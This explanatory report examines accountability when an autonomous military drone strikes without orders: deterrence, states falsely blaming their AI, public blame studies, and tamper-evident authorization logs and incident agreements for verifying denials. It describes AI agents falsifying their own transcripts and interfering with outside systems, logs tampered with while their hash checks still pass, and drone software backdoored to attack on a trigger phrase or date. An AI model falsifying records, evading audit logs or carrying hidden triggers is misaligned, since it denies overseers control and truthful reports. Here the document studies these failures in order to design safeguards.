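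#### Punishing people who ordered nothing

Retaliation after an accident harms people who had no part in any decision to attack. An essay published by the Hoover Institution defends an expanded form of deterrence as matching responsibility to capability, but it applies this to "willful inaction", when a state could have stopped a catastrophic threat and chose not to. That covers leaders who fly the drones again after a first strike, but not leaders who tested them well and were unlucky. Demanding compensation from unlucky leaders is easier to defend than killing their sailors, since somebody has to bear the loss and A benefited from the patrols.

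Indiscriminate punishment also removes a reason for restraint once an accident has begun. If A's leaders learn that their drones have bombed the station and expect the full penalty whatever they do, they may as well exploit the gap in B's radar. They also have less reason to recall the remaining drones or hand over the software. B can give them a reason to cooperate by withholding part of the penalty and making it depend on what A does next.

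#### Escalation

B's punishment may start the war it was meant to prevent. Sacks distinguishes accidental escalation, which nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state deliberately takes a step that its opponent regards as escalatory but it does not. Both could happen in the strait in one night if B answered an unordered strike by bombing the drone base and considered its reply measured.

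*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a warning that a crisis would be extremely hard to calm if one side mistook a military AI accident for aggression. It recommends that governments agree on ways to communicate before they deploy autonomous weapons. For B, that would mean explaining its graded policy to A in peacetime, so that A could recognise a limited response as limited.

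If A refuses to ground the drones and B disables the computers that run them, this forced shutdown can also escalate the conflict. Generous and colleagues suggest that how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be depends on how much the rival's armed forces rely on that infrastructure. If the data centre that runs the drones also runs A's air defences, A may take the attack as preparation for an invasion. A retaliatory strike after the danger had passed would probably be unlawful.

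#### Accidents that no care prevents

If A has already taken every sensible precaution, punishing it for an accident cannot make its drones safer. The penalty then only hurts A and, through the term *ar*, slightly weakens deterrence. B could exempt such accidents, but it would have to judge whether A had taken those precautions, which is hard because A holds the test records.

But even a careful A can choose how often it flies. In the earlier example of 20 patrols a day, halving the number would cut the chance of at least one unordered strike in a year from 52 to 31 per cent. If A is penalised for every accident, it has a reason to drop the patrols that matter least to it. A rule that punished only carelessness would not give A that reason, because it could fly as many well-tested drones as it liked without penalty.

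## Would a state blame its AI for an attack it ordered?

Suppose that A's admiral ordered the strike with his president's approval, and that the ministry's statement is a lie. Many people in B will suspect this. A may still gain from the lie, because governments often benefit from denials that hardly anyone believes.

### Denials that few people believe

Plausible deniability means arranging an operation so that a government can credibly claim to have had no part in it. A 1948 US directive required this of covert action. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that large operations rarely met the standard. They find that in many supposedly secret operations, the sponsor's role was apparent but the sponsor did not acknowledge it. In the mid-1960s, for example, Egypt's President Nasser knew enough about Britain's secret operation against Egyptian interests in Yemen to send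 the people running it a Christmas card.

British officials of the time, among themselves, called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's role, and "deniable" if ministers thought it politically feasible to deny that role in Parliament or at the United Nations, whatever the evidence.

Cormac and Aldrich think such denials let a state show resolve without escalating to open war. Doubt about who is fighting also slows alliances like NATO, whose members have to agree before they act, whereas an open admission would invite condemnation and retaliation.

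Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018) explains why the other side may go along with the deception. Winter-Levy (2019) summarises its main puzzle in *Keeping the Adversary’s Secrets Secret*. During the Korean War, US intelligence found that Soviet pilots were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat against UN forces, yet both the Soviet Union and the United States hid this from the public. Carson argues that both governments feared a wider war. Publicity would have let American hawks push their leaders into a harsher response. By keeping quiet, each government also showed the other that it wanted to limit the fighting.

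Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, disputes explanations based on risk. He argues that covert action serves the stories about threats that matter to the audiences on whom a government's power depends. If he is right, the reaction of A's own supporters to its excuse may matter more than that of B's leaders and the hawks who press them, who are the main audience in Carson's account.

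### Russian soldiers in Crimea and eastern Ukraine

On 27 February 2014, armed men in green uniforms without insignia seized the regional parliament in Crimea, which belonged to Ukraine. *From ‘Not Us’ To ‘Why Hide It?’* (Schreck, 2019) traces how Russia's account of them changed.

| Date | What Russian officials said |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2014 | The ambassador to the European Union said there were no Russian troops at Simferopol airport |
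| 4 March 2014 | President Vladimir Putin called the men local self-defence units and said anyone could buy such a uniform in a shop |
| 17 April 2014 | Putin said Russian officers had stood behind the local forces |
| March 2015 | Putin said he had ordered in marines and military intelligence special forces |
| 2018 | Putin told an Austrian interviewer, "I did not deny anything" |

On the day Putin said that anyone could buy such uniforms in shops, a soldier in Crimea told Ukrainian journalists on camera that he and his colleagues were Russians. Russia still kept up its denial until after the referendum of 16 March and the annexation two days later. By April it was too late for the truth to help anyone stop the takeover. These events don't show how much the denial helped Russia, since Ukraine might not have fought for Crimea anyway.

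Putin made the April admission on a live television programme. Minutes earlier, according to Charter97's *Putin acknowledges Crimea was seized by Russian servicemen* (2014), he had dismissed reports of Russian units in eastern Ukraine as nonsense, saying the best proof was that the people there had taken off their masks.

That August, Ukraine captured ten Russian paratroopers about 20 km inside its territory. Russia could not plausibly call them locals, and a source in its defence ministry instead said they had accidentally crossed an unmarked stretch of the border while on patrol. Ukraine's military replied that they had been on a special mission.

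This excuse is the closest to blaming an AI, because it admits whose forces they were and disputes only their orders. Russia turned to it after the capture of its soldiers made it useless to deny that the forces were Russian. A would probably do the same. If B had little evidence of where the drones came from, A would say they were someone else's, but B has the wreckage, so A has more reason to blame the software.

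### What A gains by blaming its AI

Ukraine could question the paratroopers, and it published videos of some of them, but B has no prisoners to question. In an older practice, leaders disown and punish subordinates when an operation is exposed. Cormac and Aldrich call these subordinates "rogue elephants", but a dismissed officer may reveal the order. A avoids this difficulty by blaming software, because it doesn't have to end an officer's career.

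Blaming the AI spares A from having to silence a scapegoat, but it leaves other witnesses. The admiral and whoever loaded the target list still know that A ordered the attack, and if A has to alter its logs, the people who do that will know too.

A software fault is also hard to disprove. Even thousands of reruns may miss a rare fault, and A can say that it has since updated the software. B can usually check more of the details in a human excuse, such as whether a pilot was ill or a patrol lost its map.

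Finally, blaming the AI gives both governments a way to de-escalate. State A can express regret without admitting aggression, and State B can accept compensation without seeming to tolerate an invasion of its airspace.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that robots able to make their own decisions would be independent enough for people to deny responsibility for what they did, but too unlike people to be blamed meaningfully. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that someone of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. If A's defence minister had publicly done so before the first patrol, A could not deny that someone was answerable for the strike, even if it claimed that nobody had ordered it.

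### Do people blame leaders less when a machine did the harm?

In 2017, after its main domestic rival went bankrupt, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for a jump in fares. The public stayed angry, and the head of Germany's cartel office said that companies can't hide behind algorithms. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested this claim in *Hiding Behind Machines*.

The 149 participants each solved ten puzzles. Every participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide a third person's bonus. For about half of them, the delegate was another participant. For the rest, it was an algorithm programmed to be as accurate as the people in the room. The third person could then raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4.

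| Who caused the failure | Average reward, human delegate available | Average reward, machine delegate available |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser | €0.73 | €0.85 |
| The delegate | €0.83 | €1.30 |

Choosers whose machine failed did better than choosers who failed by themselves. The difference was statistically significant, but it was not for choosers whose human delegate failed. The benefit of using a machine was only 44 cents, and Feier and colleagues tested the two groups separately, which does not establish that machines shift blame more than people do. Participants also didn't exploit the effect. They delegated to the machine 56 per cent of the time and to a person 46 per cent, a gap that chance could explain.

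Military examples give some support to the idea. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. When a mistake killed civilians, participants blamed the drone's operator less if the drone was more autonomous. But this may not help a president, because the blame taken off the operator may fall on whoever chose the system.

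People are also prepared to blame the machine. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, found that participants in the United States, Japan and Germany were considerably willing to hold an autonomous weapon morally responsible for a war crime. But blaming the machine need not excuse its owners. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants rated forward-looking responsibility, which concerns duties rather than past guilt, at an average of 3.27 for an AI, 4.33 for its developer and 4.93 for its user. A's navy is the user of the drones, and A may be the developer too.

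The benefit to A's leaders is therefore uncertain, and probably greater at home than abroad. B's public would be judging a rival whose weapon had just killed four of their compatriots, and many would suspect that A's leaders had ordered the attack. The participants in Feier's experiment, by contrast, knew that nobody had meant to harm the third person.

### What the excuse costs

Russia admitted nothing in its first denials over Crimea. If A blames its AI, it admits that the drones were its own and that it lost control of armed aircraft. The first admission establishes the drones' origin and gives B a strong claim to reparation. The second would make A look weak, whereas Cormac and Aldrich describe how unacknowledged operations helped the Kremlin appear omnipotent.

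B will then want to know what else runs the same software. If A's missile batteries do, B's generals have a new reason to put their forces on alert. An ally that hosts A's drones may ask A to remove them, and a foreign customer may cancel its order. B will also demand that A ground the fleet and let inspectors in.

B can learn something from these costs only if they would be higher for a lying state than for an honest one. Suppose that B's acceptance of the excuse is worth 20 to A and that the costs are as follows (all figures are invented).

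| Cost to A of blaming its AI | If nobody ordered the strike | If A ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment at losing control | 5 | 5 |
| Grounding the drones | 4 | 6 |
| Military secrets that inspectors learn | 3 | 3 |
| Risk that inspectors find the order | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 26 |

Grounding the drones is slightly worse for a guilty A because it had further plans for them. The 12 is a 40 per cent chance of exposure multiplied by a loss of 30. An innocent A will make the claim here, since 12 is less than 20. A guilty A does better to keep quiet or say something else, so B can believe the claim.

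The embarrassment doesn't help B tell a guilty state from an innocent one. Nearly all the difference between their totals comes from the inspection. If A picks the inspectors and cuts the chance of exposure to 10 per cent, the guilty state's total falls to 17 and both kinds of state will blame the AI. Both will also blame it if B settles for an apology.

A demand can also be too harsh. If inspectors would learn secrets worth 12 to A instead of 3, an innocent A's total loss from complying rises to 21, and it will refuse to let them in. B would then mistake the refusal for a sign of guilt. B does best to ask for things that would endanger a guilty state but only inconvenience an innocent one. For example, it could ask A to let a neutral expert search the command logs for an order and report only whether there was one.

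### How often can a state use the excuse?

Suppose that A's drones really do attack without orders once in ten years on average, and that each accident is independent of the others. The number of accidents in a year then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare independent events, with an average λ of 0.1. The chance of three or more in one year is

1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) ≈ 0.00015,

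or about once in 6,500 years. If A blames its AI for three attacks between January and December, B seems entitled to laugh.

B still has to compare that figure with the chance that A would order three strikes this year and blame the AI for all of them. If B put that chance at 1 per cent beforehand, the odds that A is lying are 0.01 to 0.00015, or about 65 to 1.

A can make a good reply that the accidents were not independent. All its drones run one model, so a single flawed update could make the whole fleet dangerous at once. Suppose such an update arrives in one year out of 30 and causes an average of three accidents that year, and there are no accidents in other years. The long-run rate is still one accident in ten years, but the chance of three or more accidents in a given year is now 1/30 × 0.58, or about 0.02, which is more than a hundred times higher than before. The odds that A is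 lying fall to about 1 to 2.

The events of 2026 support A's reply, because they show that real failures among AI agents do come in clusters. OpenAI's agents interfered with several outside systems within a few months, and one model accounted for nearly all the misconduct in the British test.

B can check whether these attacks look like the result of a shared flaw. If they are, they should begin after an update and involve the same error, and some should bring A no benefit or hit A's own property. If A blames a corrupted map in March, a jammed signal in June and a misread radar in October, it is again claiming three independent accidents, and the low probability of that applies.

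By giving this reply, A also commits to grounding every drone until it has fixed the flaw, and after that it can hardly blame the same flaw again.

None of this catches a state that waits and falsely blames its AI for one valuable strike every ten years, because its rate of claimed accidents would exactly match an honest state's accident rate.

### Claiming an accident as deliberate

A state may also tell the opposite lie and present an attack it did not order as its own decision. Japan did something like this in 1931. On 18 September, officers of its Kwantung Army blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in north-eastern China, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to occupy Manchuria. The cabinet in Tokyo had not ordered this and at first tried to contain it, but it told other countries that the army had acted in self-defence. A year later Japan recognised the puppet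 state the army had set up.

A's leaders might reason in the same way if a rogue AI destroyed the radar station. Admitting the truth would invite inspectors and alarm allies. It might also encourage A's enemies to test a navy that can't control its weapons. Claiming the strike would let A keep the gap in B's radar coverage and look strong at home. Leaders can gain support even from an operation that fails. Cormac and Aldrich note that President Kennedy was astounded when his approval rating reached 82 per cent after the Bay of Pigs, the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba. They attribute the rating to his looking like a man of action.

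This lie may be more dangerous for B than the false excuse. B would prepare for the next step of a plan that does not exist, and might bomb the drone base to punish A for an attack nobody ordered. The software that chose the radar station would still be running, and A could not ask B for help against it without revealing the lie.

B might notice that A's conduct does not fit its claim to have ordered the attack. A government that orders an attack usually wants something and says what it is. If A makes no demands, quietly recalls all its other drones and sends engineers to the base overnight, B should wonder whether anyone ordered the strike.

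Whether A blames its AI for an attack on B depends partly on how B punishes accidents. If B punishes A equally whether or not A ordered the attack, admitting an accident would embarrass A without reducing its punishment. If B punishes accidents more lightly, A has a reason to admit a real accident, but also a reason to claim one when it ordered the attack.

### Why B might accept an excuse it doesn't believe

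In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in Syria. The Russian government did not acknowledge them as its own, and Cormac and Aldrich write that this helped defuse a potential crisis. The United States had little reason to press Russia for an admission, which would have turned the deaths into a clash between two nuclear powers.

B could treat A's excuse the same way. If its leaders publicly call the strike deliberate, they may have to retaliate whether or not they think it wise. The comparison with Korea is imperfect because the two governments there hid the fighting itself, and B cannot hide a burning radar station. Winter-Levy points out that satellite images and smartphones have made secret operations much harder to conceal. But satellite images can't show whether A's leaders ordered the strike, so a false story about intent may last longer than one about who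 was fighting.

B can also use the excuse against A by demanding the measures that a real malfunction would call for. A has said that its drones are out of control, so it can hardly object to grounding them, paying for the damage and letting an expert look for the fault. If A refuses, it has to explain why it wants to keep flying drones that it calls defective.

The main drawback, which Carson acknowledges in E-International Relations' interview *Austin Carson* (2019), is that covert intervention becomes less risky when rivals keep each other's secrets, so governments may do more of it. He calls this something of a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else limits the consequences. He adds that a state can punish a rival without exposing it, and that he has studied whether covert retaliation can do this. His theory concerns long covert campaigns within limited wars,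 so it applies only loosely to a single night's strike in peacetime.

B would have to make sure A knew that B did not believe the excuse. B's foreign minister could say in public that B "has noted" A's explanation, and its ambassador could tell A in private that B would treat a second such accident as an attack A had ordered. The private message might leak, and B's leaders would then have to explain to the technicians' families why they had pretended to believe A.

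## Could a state prove that it did not order an attack?

Suppose A is telling the truth and wants to prove it. Its navy could show B a file of every order it sent to the drones, none of which mentions the radar station, but B would suspect that A had written the file after the attack. A could remove that suspicion with an authorization record, which is a tamper-evident record of the orders given to a weapon or an AI agent. A still could not prove that nobody gave the order, because an admiral can give an order without recording it.

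### Gubrud and Altmann's proposal of 2013

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed such records for a different purpose. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that wanted a treaty banning weapons that choose their own targets. Drones under human control would remain legal, but different software could let the same drone choose its own targets. Armed forces would find inspection of the software too intrusive. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that the owner could upload another version soon after the inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann therefore wanted states to be able to show, after an attack, that a person had ordered it.

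In their scheme, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this recording. A "glass box", with hardware and software that anyone may examine, stores only the time and a short code computed from the recording. A second glass box on the weapon logs the moment of firing and receives the station's short code over the radio link. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the short codes. If someone later questions an attack, the state hands over the recording and the inspectors check it against the code they hold.

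Gubrud and Altmann had in mind proving that an officer ordered a strike, which one genuine recording is enough to do. A has to prove that nobody ordered it, and a recording can't show that. Under their treaty, a strike with no recorded command would also suggest that A had used a banned weapon, so A could support its claim of innocence only by admitting that it had used one.

### A worked example with three orders

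The short code is a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length string computed from a file of any size. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a file without revealing its contents.

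Suppose A's navy sends its drones three orders the day before the strike. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Time | Order | Hash of the entry | Running hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Patrol the strait and stay 10 km from B's coast | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 14:00 | Escort the convoy | b309 | 52fa, from 7c1e and b309 |
| 20:00 | Continue the patrol and keep weapons locked | e8d4 | 19b6, from 52fa and e8d4 |

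An officer signs each order with a secret key, much as OpenAI's software signs ChatGPT agent's requests to websites. The logging software adds a random number to the signed order and hashes the result. It then hashes that hash together with the previous running hash to produce a new running hash, forming a hash chain. If A later changed the 08:00 order, every running hash after it would change. At 21:00 A sends the last running hash, 19b6, to a custodian in state D.

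The drones strike at 02:00. A wants to show B the first and last orders but keep the convoy secret, so it hands over the full entries for 08:00 and 20:00 and only the hash b309 for 14:00. B hashes the two full entries and gets 7c1e and e8d4. Combining 7c1e with b309 gives 52fa, and combining 52fa with e8d4 gives 19b6, which matches the copy in D. The random number stops B from finding the hidden order by hashing likely texts until one of them gives b309.

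B now knows that the two open entries existed by 21:00 and that nobody has altered them since, but it does not know that A sent them at 08:00 and 20:00, because A could have written all three entries at 20:59. A valid signature shows only which key signed an order, not who used it. The deposit also does not cover the five hours before the strike, although A could narrow that gap by making a deposit every few minutes.

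Linking hashes is a well-established method. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and notes that a related kind of log already tracks website certificates across the internet.

### How an intact log can omit the order

The hash in D would still match if the admiral had sent a fourth order at 20:30 and the software had never logged it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure with aider, a coding assistant. They gave it a hash chain over its own log and then made it log falsely. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

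Logs can also lose entries without tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, omitted some of the model's actions from its logs because it did not record replies it had rejected. Careful reading does not reliably reveal tampering either. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 logs in one place and asked readers which logs were false. One AI model caught 49 per cent of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals, while human readers caught 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent.

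Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no method of reading a log can fully solve the problem. Zhao writes about business claims such as "a person approves every external email", but the argument also applies to A's denial. The log would be identical whether nobody ordered the strike or the admiral ordered it and A left the order out. An auditor who reads only the log cannot tell which happened, and so can only call the question undecidable. Proving A guilty is much easier, because a single authentic order to bomb the station would disprove its denial.

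The admiral could also bypass the logged system, for instance by giving a technician a new target list on a memory stick. Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes would record what happened at a registered console and on the weapon, but not a conversation in the hangar.

Even a log of every order on every channel would not show how A had built the AI. Months earlier, engineers could have trained the drones' software to bomb the station whenever it received the words "continue the patrol". The 20:00 order would then be an order to attack, and A could safely show it to B. Or they could have trained the software to attack on a certain date, with no order at all.

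### A record that A does not write

Dai and colleagues found that comparing a program's log with a separate record, which the program could not alter, exposed tampering far better than reading the log carefully. They kept the record outside the program and included everything that passed between the program and the AI model. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

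Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, assume that the suspects write the record. They propose placing recorders at five points that an agent cannot avoid, such as where it calls its model or uses a tool, and numbering the entries so that a missing one leaves a gap. The operator would also publish a signed list of which channels it does and does not record. Investigators could then tell whether evidence had gone missing or had never existed.

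Numbering the orders could make the wreckage more useful to B. Each drone would store the number of the last order it received, so if B recovered a drone that had stored number 4, A couldn't claim that the log ended at 3. But A writes the drones' software and could exempt a secret order from the count.

Sardianos and colleagues concede that nobody can defeat a dishonest recorder from within a single organisation. Investigators can only hope to find that its record contradicts one kept by someone else. In the strait, the whole path from the admiral to the drones lies inside A's navy, so the best outside record may be B's. If B's receivers picked up an encrypted transmission to the drones at 01:40 and A's log has no entry for it, A needs to explain the missing entry, even if B cannot read the message.

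### Technical remedies and their weaknesses

#### Weapons that need a signed order

A could build drones that cannot release a bomb without a valid order. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes giving each of several designated officers a separately run software lock, with hardware that prevents the use of force unless every lock allows it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that run only with a signed licence and use random one-time numbers so that nobody can reuse an old one. A drone could reject old orders in the same way.

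Such a lock would prevent many unordered strikes. It would also take away most of A's excuse, since B would assume that any bomb dropped had been ordered. But A builds the lock and could leave a way around it. The drones might also need a radio link at the moment of attack. An enemy would jam that link in a war, so the navy would probably want a mode that works without it.

The order must also be narrow. Zhao wants each approval to cover the exact action, so permission to send an email names the recipient and includes the attachment's hash. An equivalent order to the drones would name the target and the weapon, and an order as broad as "keep the strait open" should not unlock the bombs.

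#### Secure hardware

Special chips could sign log entries and resist tampering, but A would have them in its own hangars for years. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports major weaknesses in the protected areas of processors from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. B would also have to trust whoever made the chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examined ways to detect tampering between design and manufacture and found no single technique sufficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but adds that they help to detect tampering and do not prevent it.

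*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and hash all the traffic. Optical splitters would give each side its own copy of the signal, so each could check the other's equipment instead of relying on a chip that both trust. An inspector could later demand the data behind any hash.

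The device is meant to expose large amounts of undeclared AI work, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 at random has about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. If A has falsified just one record in a set of a million, to hide an order, the same check has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. The design also does not limit hidden messages sent into the data centre. An order to attack could be sent this way, and it could be as short as one bit if the target were already stored in the software.

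In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check what a country does with its AI chips. Three use hardware and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They designed all six for projects that use thousands of chips over several months, so the hardware methods suit a drone poorly. The methods that rely on people suit a drone better and need little preparation. For example, B could ask to interview the drone crews separately, although the result would depend on how well a guilty crew could lie. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are still in research and development.

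#### Inspecting captured drones

If A had lodged a hash of the drones' software before the strike, B could compare it with a hash of the software in the wreckage. A match would prove that the drones carried the version A had registered, but not what A had trained that version to do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts verifying AI with verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could tell missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement exists for AI, and methods for examining a model's inner workings do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

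#### Neutral custody

The custodian in D is easy to set up and learns almost nothing, since it holds only hashes. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could fill this role even without a treaty. But D might lose a deposit or hold one back under pressure from A. *Notarized Agents* (2026) notes that the operator of a log can hand over ten receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten will pass every check. It recommends several independent logs. A and B would then have to agree in advance which custodians counted and require the same hash to go to all of them. Otherwise, A could keep two different logs, lodge the hash of one in D and the hash of the other in state E, and later mention only the one that shows no order to attack.

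#### Proofs that reveal one fact

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical procedure for showing that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. A could use one to prove that none of the entries behind 19b6 contains the radar station's coordinates, while keeping all three orders secret.

However, the statement has to be precise enough for a computer to check, and an order to "silence whatever is tracking the convoy" contains no coordinates. A neutral expert could read the orders and judge what they meant, but both sides would have to trust the expert. Both methods cover only what is in the log.

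### Secrecy, intruders and the AI itself

Altmann would let a state delay opening its records for months, though probably not much longer than a year, so that they no longer help an enemy in battle. But B may have to choose its response within days. An expert who can read the orders at once and report one fact would suit B better than full disclosure a year later. Malik and colleagues point out that democracies already have oversight bodies that are allowed to see classified operational material. Such a body in A could check the orders quickly, but B would want more than the word of A's own politicians. A sudden run of deposits might itself reveal that an operation was about to begin. A could avoid this by making deposits at fixed times, whether or not it had sent any orders.

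Somebody could also falsify an honest state's log. If C steals the admiral's key, it can sign an order to bomb the station, and the hash chain will preserve the forgery just as it would preserve a real order. Gubrud and Altmann wanted operators and commanders to keep their codes in physical keys that they controlled at all times, which would make such a theft harder.

The drones' own software might also falsify the log, as OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts. Hashes protect what A has already deposited, and *NovaFabric* credits Schneier and Kelsey with a way to protect entries written before a break-in. Neither protects entries written after the break-in. A should therefore record each order before it reaches the AI, on a machine the AI cannot write to. Sardianos and colleagues add that the recorders should not be AI agents, because an agent can be swayed by text in the material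 it records.

### Identifiers and logging rules for AI agents

Most recent work on such records concerns businesses. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls for each agent to have a unique identifier and to sign every action with a key tied to it. These signatures, like those on ChatGPT agent's requests, would not show who sent the agent. Sardianos and colleagues write that no identity standard in use traces an agent's authority back to a person.

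Zhao discusses a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records and does not accept a click in the agent's own chat window as authorisation. But the minimum record it requires includes only the action requested, not details such as the recipient. For a weapon, that would mean logging "strike" without the target. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that hashes agents' actions and can reveal selected ones, but states explicitly that the system does not guarantee that every action reaches the recorder.

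The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. It exempts military systems, so A's navy would need another reason to keep good records. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a rule that would provide one. A state would be responsible for harm done by its autonomous cyber weapon unless it could show that the weapon had met a set standard of human control and had then acted outside its programmed limits. It could not show this without records. The drawback is that a state with good records might avoid paying for a malfunction, whereas under the prevailing view of current law it would probably have to pay.

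### Agreements to report and discuss accidents

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The state whose weapon was involved would also try to make it harmless or destroy it. The agreement did not require either side to prove that an incident was an accident.

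A prompt warning can be good evidence, because an attacker who gives one loses the advantage of surprise. Suppose A had called B at 01:50 to say that twelve drones had stopped responding and were heading for the coast. B could have shot them down, and a state that wanted the radar destroyed would rarely take that risk. However, A can warn B only if it notices in time that something is wrong.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with more ordinary trouble between American and Soviet forces, whose ships had collided and whose aircraft had made threatening passes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two navies agreed to avoid collisions, stop simulating attacks on each other's ships, report incidents through their naval attachés and meet every year to review the agreement. The U.S. Naval Institute writes that the agreement was possible only because the Soviets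 accepted general rules of conduct instead of fixed distances.

The annual meetings continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the Americans considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review existed to deal with such complaints and that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach. The delegation went but declined the lavish social programme.

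In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He was praising his own navy's work, and the fall may have had other causes. Similar meetings could still give B a history of the smaller faults in A's drones, which it badly lacks. A might find complaints harder to act on than the Soviet navy did, because it would have to find the cause of a software fault before it could stop it, while an admiral can order a crew to stop a manoeuvre.

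Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed adapting this model in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2021). Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near another state's forces. States could also share information about deployments in disputed areas, set up a hotline, keep the systems out of some places and mark them to show how autonomous they are. One aim is to reduce doubt about whether a person intended what a machine did.

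Horowitz and Scharre's strongest argument is that a rival can watch what a drone does even though it cannot inspect the code. If A had promised to keep its drones 10 km from the coast, B's radar operators would have seen the breach before any bomb fell and could have used the hotline. Marking drones is less reliable, because A could paint any label on them. Horowitz and Scharre also acknowledge that states abandon rules they find too burdensome, as they did with the limits on submarine warfare in the First World War. China and the United States signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued.

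Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to the think tank to study whether such an agreement was feasible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* still lists the proposed agreement only as a possibility, although it appeared after the presidents of the United States and China had agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

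A and B could use such an agreement to settle how they would examine the records. Pakistan demanded a joint inquiry only after India's missile had landed, and India investigated alone. If A and B chose the custodian, the expert and the questions in peacetime, A would find it harder to refuse an examination after a strike, and B would have a reason to wait for the answers.
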